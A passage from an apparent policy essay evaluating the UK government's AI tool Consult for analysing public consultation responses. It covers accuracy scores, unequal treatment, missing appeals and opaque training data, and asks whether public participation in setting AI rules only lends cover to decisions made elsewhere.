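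Reviewers don't accept everything they see. In the benefits consultation, some people responded through a campaign's website, where one question asked how losing a disability benefit would affect their lives. When pairs of reviewers checked these responses, Consult's F1 scores were only about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round with single reviewers, Consult scored 0.86. Incubator for AI finds this encouraging. Officials may have improved the themes between rounds, but a jump this large needs an explanation, especially when the respondents had so much to lose.

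The same evaluation includes a valuable check for unequal treatment. Reviewers found a theme missing from the list in 4.4% of responses from disabled people and the same share of responses from other people, and Consult's F1 scores for the two groups were almost identical. However, the evaluation's test of the ranking left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes can move a rare theme a long way up or down. In a consultation with 10,000 responses, the test would leave out a problem that 400 people raised.

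### Who gets a human reader

The water review shows that members of the public are most likely to depend on such a tool. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through campaigns. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. Consult helped find the themes in written answers that followed the questionnaire, which came mostly from the public. This division of work is practical because long technical documents don't fit a list of themes. But it also means that customers, unlike water companies, couldn't count on a human reading their answers.

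It may soon be normal for officials not to check every consultation response by hand. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* says that they will stop checking each one in major consultations, though they will still review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to check only a share of responses, but said they first needed more confidence in the tool.

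People need a way to challenge how Consult treats what they wrote. DSIT says there is no appeals process because Consult makes no decisions, and that departments handle complaints about responses under their existing guidance. But people can complain only about mistakes they know of. If Consult files a shopkeeper's letter about deliveries under "general opposition", she will never find out. Consult already produces a reason for each theme it assigns, so a department could send her the themes and reasons and let her correct them. Greater Cambridge similarly lets residents amend the AI's summary of their comments.

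Consult's code is public, so outsiders can read the instructions it gives to GPT-4o. They can't examine the preference data used to train that model. In its record, DSIT doesn't say who compared or rated the model's answers, how many people did so, or what instructions they had, and it calls the model's decision-making opaque. The evaluations partly make up for this by measuring how well the tool sorts responses, but they show much less about whose preferences determine which themes are dropped when the list gets shorter.

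According to DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the department can't currently take on new consultations. Before the wider release in 2027, it could have officials assign themes to a few hundred responses without seeing the themes Consult assigned. It could also ask its supplier for a basic description of the annotators, and publish the answer or the refusal.

### Does taking part only lend cover?

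Critics of such exercises argue that participation makes decisions look public when somebody else has already made them. OpenAI chose the requests, the answers, the model that applied its rules and the people who reviewed the proposals, and could then announce that the public largely agreed with it. Anthropic based the length of the public's constitution on that of its own. The British government credits Consult with speeding up the decision to abolish the water regulator, but listing the themes faster doesn't show that the responses influenced the decision. None of this proves that anybody acted in bad faith, but it does mean that the participants couldn't have stopped anyone who did.

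Participation can also make people less watchful. In the experiment on workplace policies, seeing other participants' views raised trust in a result that the researchers had fixed in advance. Huang and colleagues raise a related concern, that work like theirs could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. They also avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

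Defenders of these projects can reply that a few employees would otherwise have written the rules. About half the concepts in the public's constitution differed from Anthropic's, and OpenAI agreed to change its Model Spec. Publication also exposes a project to criticism. Anyone can see that CoVal-core dropped the moral objection, or that two themes changed places in Scotland, only because the researchers and officials released the evidence. A company that asks nobody and publishes nothing avoids such criticism, but that should not count in its favor.

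This is a good reason to publish the answers, but a weaker reason to ask for them. If a company surveys a thousand people and keeps the results to itself, the public gains nothing, though the company can say it consulted people. Even published input is worth little if no possible answer could have changed what the company did. A commitment made beforehand is the best evidence that the answers could have changed the decision. OpenAI, for example, could have said what level of disagreement would lead it to revise a rule, and the Incubator for AI could have named a score at which it would advise a department not to use Consult.

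The participants' check also needs limits. A thousand annotators can judge well whether a developer has understood them, but they have no authority to overrule an elected council. On Mill Road, the council could announce before the annotators start that they will help decide when to call opinion "divided" in a summary and how much space to give practical problems, but not whether to report the count. It could promise to adopt any rule that three quarters of them support, or explain in writing why it won't, and to show them the final wording before training begins. If the council has already decided to keep the bus lane, it should say so and ask the shopkeepers only about the loading hours.
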